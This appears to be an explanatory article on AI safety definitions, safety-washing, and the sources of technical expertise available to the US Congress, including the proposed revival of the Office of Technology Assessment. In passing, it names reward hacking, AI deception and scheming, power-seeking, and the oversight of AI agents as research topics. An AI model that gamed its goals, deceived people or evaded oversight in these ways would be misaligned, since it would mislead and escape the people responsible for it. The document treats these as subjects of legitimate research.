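# Can legislators tell real AI safety work from safety rhetoric? Expertise, public funding and law

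## What does it mean to call a project AI safety work?

AI safety is the field of research and practice that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its technical agenda to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which posed five problems for engineers. These included reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in the goal its designers gave it, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. The field now also includes theories about how very advanced systems might behave, tests for dangerous abilities, methods for reading what happens inside a model, and proposals for laws. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that researchers still have no agreed rule for what belongs in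 the field. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, call it "poorly defined and inconsistently measured".

This vagueness matters in practice for lawmakers because legislatures fund safety research and write safety rules, and companies use the word "safety" at hearings. Where the field's boundary is drawn affects which projects get money and, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, which researchers count as experts when politicians want advice.

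### Three claims in one sentence of testimony

Suppose the chief scientist of an AI company tells a committee, "Our assistant is safe, our company puts safety first, and the research we ask you to fund will make tomorrow's AI safer." The scientist is making separate claims about a product, an organisation and a research project, and a legislator would need different evidence to check each one.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. To support a claim that the assistant is safe in this sense, the witness would have to say which harms the company looked for, among which users and in what settings. The company would then have to produce test results from similar settings and a record of what went wrong after release.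 Laboratory scores alone are not enough. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, the work of 96 experts, acknowledged that existing assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, a passage that Dobbe (2025) discusses in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

Whether a company "puts safety first" depends on its conduct over time. The evidence is what the company promised, whether it kept the promise when that meant giving something up, and how much outsiders could see for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assemble such evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, picks indicators, collects evidence on each company, grades it and convenes an independent review panel. In the July 2026 edition Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got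 a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Different indicators might well reorder the companies, but the index looks at behaviour, which is better evidence than the companies' own prose. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments and left accountability unclear. Their close reading is good evidence of how the companies talk about safety, but it did not examine how they act.

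The claim about research is a forecast. Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, so the witness needs a result showing that the method works on some present system and an argument that the result will carry over to later ones. That argument relies on what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call an auxiliary premise, which is independent of the experiments. Two papers could report much the same experiments while only one presents the work as a contribution to the safety of future AI. A committee that read the two abstracts would think that one project was safety work and the other was not. The committee would also want to know whether a gain in safety amounted to more than a gain in capability, meaning what the system can do.

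Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, a company can fund excellent research without being careful, and even a careful company can release a faulty product.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work, products or promises as advancing AI safety when they do little or nothing to advance it, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The word comes from "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 to describe hotels that saved on laundry by asking guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet.

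The AI version of this is "ethics-washing," a term that Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits to a talk by Chris Marsden in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner applies it to companies and governments that treat ethics as the easy alternative to binding rules. In one of his examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the company having received 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner also proposed six minimum criteria for a serious commitment to ethics, most of which a legislator can check without technical training. They include independent outside oversight, openly stated reasons for decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law.

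Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at Mainz who helped to draft the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, defined ethics-washing more sharply on slides at the European Parliament, as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. A month later Times Higher Education, in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), reported Metzinger's warning that technology firms were funding academic work to create an illusion of action. Yet Metzinger still saw value in the European guidelines, which industry had dominated, and on the same slides called them much better than anything China or the United States had.

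Scholl (2022) brought the term "safetywashing" to a wider audience in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from advanced AI. Scholl probably did not coin it, since one reader replied that colleagues in AI ethics had been using the word in 2018. In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) then wrote that a company can safetywash by adopting whichever theory of safety suits it, using "safety" for other qualities that the public likes, or spreading the idea that worries about AI are foolish. Ren and colleagues later gave the term a narrower technical meaning, in which researchers present gains in capability as gains in safety.

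These definitions differ over intent. Metzinger's depends on purpose, which is the thing a committee is least able to establish. Much empty safety work involves no intent to deceive. Scholl granted that people who earnestly care put up some of the hotel signs. In a comment on the post, one reader described leaving a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament, and realising afterwards that the real aim had been to do something that looked like a contribution to safety. That reader had misled nobody else. The public gets the same return on its money whether or not anyone meant to deceive, so the distinction matters mostly for the remedy. Penalties can deter a company from lying, but they do nothing for a sincere researcher who has never worked out how a project would reduce harm. Funders need to ask that researcher better questions.

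### Two ways to be wrong

A legislator can accept an empty safety claim or dismiss a true one. Accepting an empty claim wastes the grant, and it may do more harm later if a committee that believes the problem is being handled delays rules it would otherwise have written. Dismissing a true claim means that a working method goes unfunded or a sound warning is ignored. This second error is harder to notice because auditors don't review projects that never began.

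The term "safety-washing" makes the second error easier to make. A reader of Vaintrob's post objected that greenwashing claims can at least be checked against a company's carbon emissions, which anyone can look up, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. The accusation could then be used to attack people who simply favour a different approach. This is a good reason not to apply the term to a project just because one rejects its theory of safety.

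Stricter screening does not solve the problem by itself, because it can also reject more useful projects. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 projects of equal size apply for safety money, and that 30 would help and 70 are empty. A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the empty projects and 20 per cent of the useful ones funds 24 useful projects and 14 empty ones. A stricter reviewer who rejects 90 per cent of the empty projects and half of the useful ones funds 15 useful projects and 7 empty ones. The empty share of funded projects falls only from 37 to 32 per cent, while the number of useful projects rejected rises from 6 to 15. Reducing both errors at once would require better information about the projects.

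### Whose harms count?

Even a reviewer with perfect information would have to know what to count, and specialists disagree about that in good faith.

Some people reserve the term for severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control over systems more capable than people, or the use of such systems in attacks that kill thousands. They argue that if a failure might be permanent, the research has to come before the system, and that a company racing its competitors has little reason to pay for it early. The harm from biased hiring software, by contrast, is visible, and victims can already turn to courts and regulators. A broad label also lets a company train a chatbot to stop insulting people and count the expense as safety spending. Roytburg and Miller describe another objection from this side, which they call the scoping argument, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too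 vague for an engineer to build into a model.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the widest definition, under which a project is AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any size from the development and deployment of AI. Their best example is that language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text they learned from. Calling only the work on bomb-making instructions "safety" divides a single technical problem. They add that the narrow definition can serve safety-washing too, since a developer can warn of future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

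The obvious worry is that research on catastrophes would lose out under such a broad label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would only have to compete on its merits. But judging those merits means weighing an uncertain chance of enormous harm against smaller harms that are certain. Legislators find that comparison difficult, so the reply leaves the dispute for the funding panel to settle.

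*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) provides the fullest evidence that the wide usage describes existing research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk, from attacks on a model to systems that nobody can monitor. Only a small share of the papers addressed existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They also warn that tying safety to existential risk may shut out researchers who come to safety by another route, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general. A legislature should take the last of these drawbacks seriously, because a member who thinks talk of extinction is absurd may still vote to require testing of medical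 software.

The count proves less than it seems to. "Robust" was one of only three safety words in the search, so the search was bound to find many papers on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, so whether a paper counted depended partly on how it described itself. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and missed most of the work that AI companies publish themselves. The review shows that a great deal of research is called safety research, but not how much of it reduces harm.

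The two communities also tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and present social harms, which they filtered from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps. They classified papers by keyword, so part of the divide may reflect different vocabulary, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the terms of both camps. Even so, a committee that calls one expert on "AI safety" will probably hear from someone whose co-authors all share the same idea of what the term means.

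System-safety engineers reject the premise, which the other two groups tend to share, that a model can be safe on its own. Their discipline developed around software used where failure kills people. Dobbe, who applies it to AI, holds that safety is a property of the whole system in which a model operates, including the software, the operators, the work instructions and the surroundings. A model on its own can only be reliable, and reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face-recognition system can work perfectly while an official uses it to persecute a minority. A weather model that sometimes errs can serve aviation well, because pilots train for sudden changes and new measurements correct the forecast. Dobbe concludes that a developer cannot truthfully call a general-purpose model safe, because nobody has specified the setting in which it will be used.

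Treating AI safety as engineering is useful for legislators because it replaces "is it safe?" with "safe where, for whom, and with what precautions?" It works less well as a definition of the research field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that a purely engineering conception would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, and that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to a system that pursues its own goals.

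### What specialists ranked highest in 2025

A committee might hope to avoid the argument over definitions by asking specialists which research matters most. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey* (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical work on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas under 20 headings and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

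Respondents rated two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

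| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
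| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked highest, while classical machine-learning theory ranked lowest. Some areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. For instance, controlling who can access a model and through what interface scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, which suggests a need for larger and longer programmes than $10 million can fund.

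The exact order is not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to third place. Results based on more ratings are more reliable. Sixteen respondents rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured abilities, with averages of 4.38 and 4.25, and methods of evaluation scored nearly as well with 14 or 15 ratings. O'Brien and colleagues emphasize that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but respondents chose which areas to rate based on their own expertise, and people seldom think their own subject is hopeless.

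The survey's results also depend on a disputed choice of scope. Its threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion restricts it to severe harm, and the organisers chose to leave out governance and the social setting of AI, so neither Dobbe's kind of work nor most of AI ethics could have ranked first. Even work within this scope is not guaranteed to make AI safer. One respondent warned that research in the top-ranked area might speed up the capabilities it was meant to forecast.

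### One project under several definitions

A university group might want its image classifier, a program that labels pictures, to keep giving the right label when blur, noise or deliberate tampering distorts the picture.

In the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, this project is mainstream safety research, since "noise and outliers" is the largest of their eight groups. For Harding and Kirk-Giannini, it depends on the aim. A team trying to prevent misread medical scans is doing safety research, but a team trying to improve its score on a standard test is not, even if it writes identical code. Someone who reserves the term for severe risks would ask for the auxiliary premise, an argument that lessons from this classifier will hold for far more advanced systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines safety as covering settings without an attacker, so the project's work on blur and noise counts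 as safety and its work on tampering counts as security. Dobbe would agree that the team had made a component more reliable, but would make no claim about safety without knowing where the classifier would be installed.

This choice also affects how much an agency reports spending on AI safety. An agency that spent $40 million on projects like this one and $5 million on the oversight of AI agents could honestly tell a legislature that it spends either $45 million or $5 million on AI safety. Anyone who totals the AI safety grants of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main public funder of academic computer science in the United States, has to make the same choice first.

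## How much technical expertise can legislators draw on?

A member of Congress who wanted to know how much of an agency's AI safety money paid for safety work would have to ask someone else. Few members have worked in science or engineering. Members rely on their own aides, committee staff, two congressional research agencies, specialists paid by outside organisations, and briefings from companies that Congress may regulate. Until 1995 they could also ask the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress had set up to study the effects of new technology. In October 2026 five members introduced a bill to bring it back.

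### Aides, researchers and auditors

Questions about AI usually reach an aide in the member's own office first. Samuel Hammond, director of AI policy at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, hears from many of these aides. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, he says they typically tell him that their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no other direction.

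The aide may have little time to find out more. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, found that messages from constituents were overwhelming members' offices. Office budgets are fixed, so answering them leaves fewer people to work on policy. Committee staff specialise more, but there were 38 per cent fewer of them in 2015 than in 1981. The number of hearings, where members and staff can question experts in person, fell by 63 per cent between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015.

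The Congressional Research Service is part of the Library of Congress and answers members' questions on every subject that comes before them. Its specialists also give personal advice, and the 2019 study found that Congress wanted more of it. The study also found a "modest gap" in help with locating leading experts, according to the American Institute of Physics. Staff wanted a standing roster of experts because they were relying on contact lists that individual offices kept. In a field as divided as AI safety, these lists affect which side an office hears from.

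The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. According to Transformer, the team has since grown to more than 100. By April 2020 the GAO had published 16 technology assessments (expert analyses of a technology's effects and the policy options), starting with a 2002 study of biometrics at the border. The team also audits federal science programmes, so it would be well placed to find out what an agency's spending on AI safety had bought. It would find a company's claim about its own model harder to check, because the company holds most of the evidence.

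The team's position is not very secure. Congress has never given the GAO a statutory mandate for technology assessment and has instead directed the work through reports attached to spending bills. The advocacy group CSRL reported that in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to the GAO's funding. That was only a committee's proposal, but such proposals matter to a team that depends on yearly spending bills.

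### What the staff surveys measured

Most of the evidence on how well these arrangements work comes from staff satisfaction surveys. In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works to improve Congress, surveyed 184 senior staff. Kathy Goldschmidt, the main author of the survey report, and Lorelei Kelly described the results for Good Authority, a politics site. Staff rated the importance of various features for "the effective functioning of your chamber" and then answered the question "How satisfied are you with your chamber's performance in the following?"

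Eighty-one per cent of the staff said access to "high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise within the legislative branch" was very important, and 24 per cent were very satisfied with it. Eighty-three per cent said the adequacy of staff knowledge and skills was very important, and 15 per cent were very satisfied with it.

These figures look worse than they are, because staff could be satisfied without being "very satisfied". In Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, senior staff still gave their access to nonpartisan expertise a net positive score of 49 per cent, and Congress's technological infrastructure a net negative score of 23 per cent.

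The foundation repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Goldschmidt (2024) reports in *State of the Congress 2024* that the share of staff who were very satisfied with access to nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 percentage points between those two years, the largest improvement on any item about capacity. Goldschmidt credits a House committee on modernising Congress and its successor subcommittee. The rise may well be real, but its size is uncertain. Only 138 of about 2,723 invited staff took part in 2023. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points, and this sample was not random because staff chose whether to respond. The percentages also exclude anyone who gave a neutral answer or didn't know. The foundation had changed the questions slightly since 2016, so the later results are not strictly comparable with the original 24 per cent.

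An aide can be satisfied with wrong advice, particularly if they don't know enough to notice. The Congressional Capacity Survey, which political scientists ran in 2017 and 2019, is more useful here because it also measured what staff knew. Staff who had spent longer in Congress knew more about procedure and important policy topics, whatever their assigned work. But the average stay was only 3.1 years, and most staff who managed a policy portfolio had been there for one or two years.

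Many congressional staff take what they have learned into lobbying. *Congressional Brain Drain*, by Furnas and LaPira, found that about half of the staff who planned to move to the private sector wanted to become lobbyists.

LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) reports a more favourable result from a separate survey of the 2017–2018 Congress. The survey received 525 responses from more than 12,000 staff, a rate of just over 4 per cent. The two results are compatible, because capable staff who cover several subjects at once and leave after three years can do their jobs well without learning much about AI.

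None of these surveys measured whether staff could tell sound claims about AI safety from empty ones. A survey could test this by showing staff both kinds and counting how many empty claims they accepted and how many sound ones they dismissed. Without such a test, nobody can say which error is more common in Congress. More training might reduce one error while increasing the other, since an aide who has just learned about safety-washing may start to mistake sound claims for it.

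### Fellows and company briefings

Congress can get technical expertise from outside organizations. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also supports a network for more senior policymakers, which includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

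Critics object that such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. A funder can influence the advice a member receives without instructing fellows, by choosing people who already agree with it. The same applies to philanthropists as much as to companies. A donor who thinks the main danger is loss of control over advanced systems could pay for fellows who share that view, and a donor who thinks this danger is imaginary could pay for fellows who dismiss it. Either group would be giving honest advice, but the member would hear one side of a dispute among specialists and might mistake it for the view of the whole field.

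Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially when they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government, but he asked why Congress relies on the private sector for staff it could hire itself. His defence is partly persuasive, because an office without a fellow will often have nobody to help it question a company's briefing, and a fellow at least works for the member. But it does not solve the problem of selection. Members could reduce that problem by asking who pays each fellow and by consulting fellows with different backers, and a fellowship that Congress paid for would have no donor.

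Company briefings are harder to replace. Many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies with the greatest stake in how Congress regulates it, at salaries Congress cannot match. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and an obvious commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Such people are still worth hearing, since they often know things about their products that nobody outside the company knows. But legislators also need someone else at the briefing who can help them, in Kosar's words, "understand what they're not being told".

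Companies also supply draft laws. *I Want My OTA* (Kate Kohn, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes one that lobbyists were taking around Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An aide with some training would ask how anyone could show that a harm was imminent before the model's release, and which serious risks the draft would leave out, but a hurried aide might see only a new power to stop dangerous models.

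### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when most of the experts with an interest in the outcome worked for the government. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees depended on the testimony of "the very scientists who will spend the money". In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to have experts of its own.

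According to the Congressional Research Service, the law kept either party from controlling the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the two houses. A separate council of ten outside experts and the heads of the two research agencies could review OTA's work at the board's request.

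A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began when a committee chair asked for one, sometimes on behalf of the senior member of the other party or a majority of the committee. OTA's board and director could also start studies. The staff then defined the question with outside contractors and an advisory panel. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Erica Goldman, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that these panels brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed. The staff gathered evidence, wrote a draft and sent it to outside reviewers. The finished report set out the options and their consequences without recommending one, and the committee that requested it received the full text.

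OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, case studies, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings. For most of its existence, the law capped its permanent staff at 143. Its budget in its last full year was about $22 million.

The law that created OTA, which Congress never repealed, forbids the office to run laboratories or test facilities. A revived office under the same rule could judge the quality of a company's AI safety tests and explain what they left out, but it would need a government testing institute or an outside laboratory to run any new tests.

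The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took years to build trust. Goldman recounts that by 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Some board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep OTA out of party fights.

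Missile defence tested that policy. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, in 1983, and OTA later published a sceptical paper about it. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the paper politically biased and cited experts from the missile-defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory who disputed its accuracy. Gibbons had three analysts review it. They praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. OTA stood by the paper. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". But in 2016 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said OTA had recognised that the technology would not work as its supporters claimed, and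 had said so.

A legislator who knew no physics could not easily tell who was right, since a biased office and an honest one with unwelcome findings would have drawn the same complaints. An office that told Congress a company's safety claims were empty should expect similar complaints. Procedure can help a little. Heritage praised OTA's quality control in the same publication, and was most worried about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. A politically sensitive verdict on an AI company would be easier to defend if members of both parties had asked for it.

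### Why Congress closed it

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, after Republicans had won both houses on a promise of smaller government. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and describes the closure as a victory for ignorance and private industry. The debates of the time support smaller government as a motive. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, called the closure "legislative rightsizing". He conceded that OTA had done a good job but argued that the two research agencies and the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the GAO was full of auditors and accountants, not scientists. A proposal to cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and move the rest into the Congressional Research Service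 failed.

Goldman explains the closure differently: "Too few members ever used it." Research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard found that expert advice affects decisions only if it is credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to what the decision-maker has to settle at the time). Goldman, who draws on this research, thinks OTA's advice was credible and legitimate but never salient.

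Goldman's argument is based on OTA's archive and later scholarship, without a count of how many members used the office, but other evidence supports it. An ordinary member could not order a study, and critics complained that OTA served a very narrow group. Its reports were also slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that one could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision.

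The two explanations are compatible. The drive to shrink government explains why Congress was looking for something to cut in 1995, and the shortage of users helps to explain why it could close OTA while keeping the other research agencies. Republican suspicion of bias after decades of mostly Democratic control probably contributed too. Later events favour Goldman's account. Democrats have controlled both houses several times since 1995 without restoring OTA, which suggests that few members in either party missed it enough to make the political effort.

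### The 2026 bill and its rivals

On 29 October 2026 Representatives Mark Takano, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, all Democrats, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act. It would revive the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. In the sponsors' announcement, U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Casten says he has expertise in energy but not in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. He asks how many promising technologies Congress has passed over for "less useful dead ends". Most arguments for expert advice concentrate on bad projects that Congress might fund, but Casten also considers the good ones it turns down.

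The bill is meant to correct OTA's slowness. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. The office would also write longer assessments. *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, from the Federation of American Scientists, presents these as the difference between the office and the existing agencies. The GAO mainly evaluates programmes that already exist, and the Congressional Research Service has to cover every subject before Congress.

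An answer within two weeks is useful when a bill is about to come to a vote. Two weeks is enough time to find out whether a company has published the tests it refers to and whether independent researchers agree with the company's interpretation of them. It is probably too short to settle a dispute about whether a safety method will work on future models, so the office would have to say when a question needed more time.

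The staffing plan may raise the same objection as fellowships. The office could hire scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. This would keep its knowledge current in a field that changes every few months, but an engineer who expects to return to an AI company has a reason to avoid criticizing it. The old law barred OTA's director and deputy director from outside employment. A sensible addition would be a rule that bars staff on leave from assessing their own employers.

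Funding is the larger obstacle, and the bill specifies none. In the most recent request, Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) urged Congress to restart OTA in the 2026 budget with $6 million. They noted that a committee had earlier approved funding by voice vote, but the final spending law left it out. Similarly, in 2019 the House passed $6 million for OTA, but the final act contained nothing. OTA's first appropriation, $2 million for 1974, was worth $8.6 million in 2019 prices, so a new office given $6 million would start with less than the old one did. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent of OTA at its full size would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

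The bill's prospects in this Congress are poor. It was introduced about two months before the session ends in early January, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by then. No further action had been reported by early December 2026. Still, a Republican sponsor is progress. The 2023 version had 11 sponsors, all Democrats, and LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) lists no action after the bill's referral to a House committee.

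Other proposals would build on what Congress already has. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill that would write the GAO's science team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. At the start of each Congress, the team would have to tell members which technologies it could analyse for them, a direct way to create the demand that OTA lacked. It would also run its own fellowship programme, so that Congress, not a donor, would choose the fellows. The commission's companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a congressional science adviser to direct questions to the right agency and keep a database of fellows. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members to introduce both bills.

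The Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) recommends a stronger GAO team and a new OTA, each with its own specialities. That would give legislators a second opinion when experts disagree, though critics would surely repeat the charge of duplication that helped to close OTA. If Congress will pay for only one, expanding the GAO team looks like the safer choice for the next few years, because it already has users and more than 100 staff.

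### Parliaments and state capitals

Other legislatures kept offices of this kind. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run one for Germany's parliament, the Bundestag. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings for members of both houses, and the European Parliament has a panel of members that commissions studies from outside researchers.

The German office is permanent, so it could study generative AI without first spending months hiring staff, as a new office would have. According to Transformer, Germany was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT launched. A slow OTA report could take three times as long, although OTA often dealt with larger questions.

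Much of the expertise other governments have gathered serves ministers instead of legislators. Britain's science ministry brings people from industry into government for a year at a time, and its AI Security Institute, which tests models, can pay more than normal civil service salaries. Legislators need their own advisers less in a parliamentary system, where civil servants develop much of the policy, than in the United States, where Congress writes its own laws.

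American state legislatures also write their own laws, and many of their members serve only part time. By about June 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year, an average of 28 per state. At full strength, OTA produced about 33 publications a year, so it would have needed four decades to write one for each bill. No state has the resources to assess its share in depth on its own, but several states could share one assessment where their bills address the same issues.

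There is little evidence about what state legislators know about AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes an anonymous poll from March 2026 in which 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered six questions about AI. Most used AI in their work. Thirty-eight per cent were undecided about whether the government should use it more, and 39 per cent about whether students should use it for schoolwork.

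Among the Democrats, 73 per cent wanted federal regulation and 7 per cent wanted state regulation. The Republicans were more divided, with 28 per cent for federal regulation, 40 per cent for state regulation and 8 per cent for none. These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one Democrat changing an answer would move the party's figure by almost seven points.

The poll recorded legislators' opinions and habits, not their knowledge. A legislator who uses a chatbot every day may not know how its developer tested it, and one who answered "undecided" may have understood the question better than colleagues who were sure.

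## Do legislators respond to evidence or to stories?

A common fear is that when legislators can't check a technical claim, a good story will sway their decisions on funding and bills more than good evidence will. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested this on AI policy. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, offering further reading and a webinar that December.

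### The email experiment

Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about social and ethical effects. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the social and ethical story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

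The researchers then recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. (In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff put the second figure at 30 per cent.) These increases are relative, so if 100 offices in the control group had engaged, about 128 would have engaged in an equally large group that received expert information, and about 134 in one that received stories.

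Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories and expert information worked equally well, and the small gap between them gives little reason to disagree. If each type of email went to about 2,400 offices, a gap of this size could be distinguished from chance only if nearly half of the control group had engaged, which is unlikely for unsolicited email. For the same reason, a modest advantage for either type could have gone unnoticed.

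Clicks and webinar attendance are also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. A click means that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, wanted to read more. That person may have read on and disagreed, or closed the page after a minute. The experiment didn't compare truth with rhetoric either, because Williams's arrest really happened, and a single documented case is good evidence that a harm occurs, though not of how often.

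Legislators in both parties showed as much interest in social and ethical messages as in economic ones. That result may be out of date. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) counts just over 150 pieces of AI legislation in the states between 2019 and 2022, far fewer than the states considered in the first half of 2026 alone, so both parties have had many more chances to take sides since the emails went out. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more than the others, so this kind of outreach may be less likely to help the offices that know least.

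### What officials do with expert findings

Experiments that measured officials' opinions are more encouraging. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States to test how they responded to established expert findings on three policy disputes, chosen so that some findings would suit Republicans and others Democrats. Lee compared officials who had seen a finding with officials who had not, and also looked for changes in the same officials' answers. In both comparisons, officials moved towards the evidence even when it challenged their side. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced the results almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*. A mistake in the calculations is therefore unlikely, but neither study shows whether officials who change a survey answer would also change a vote.

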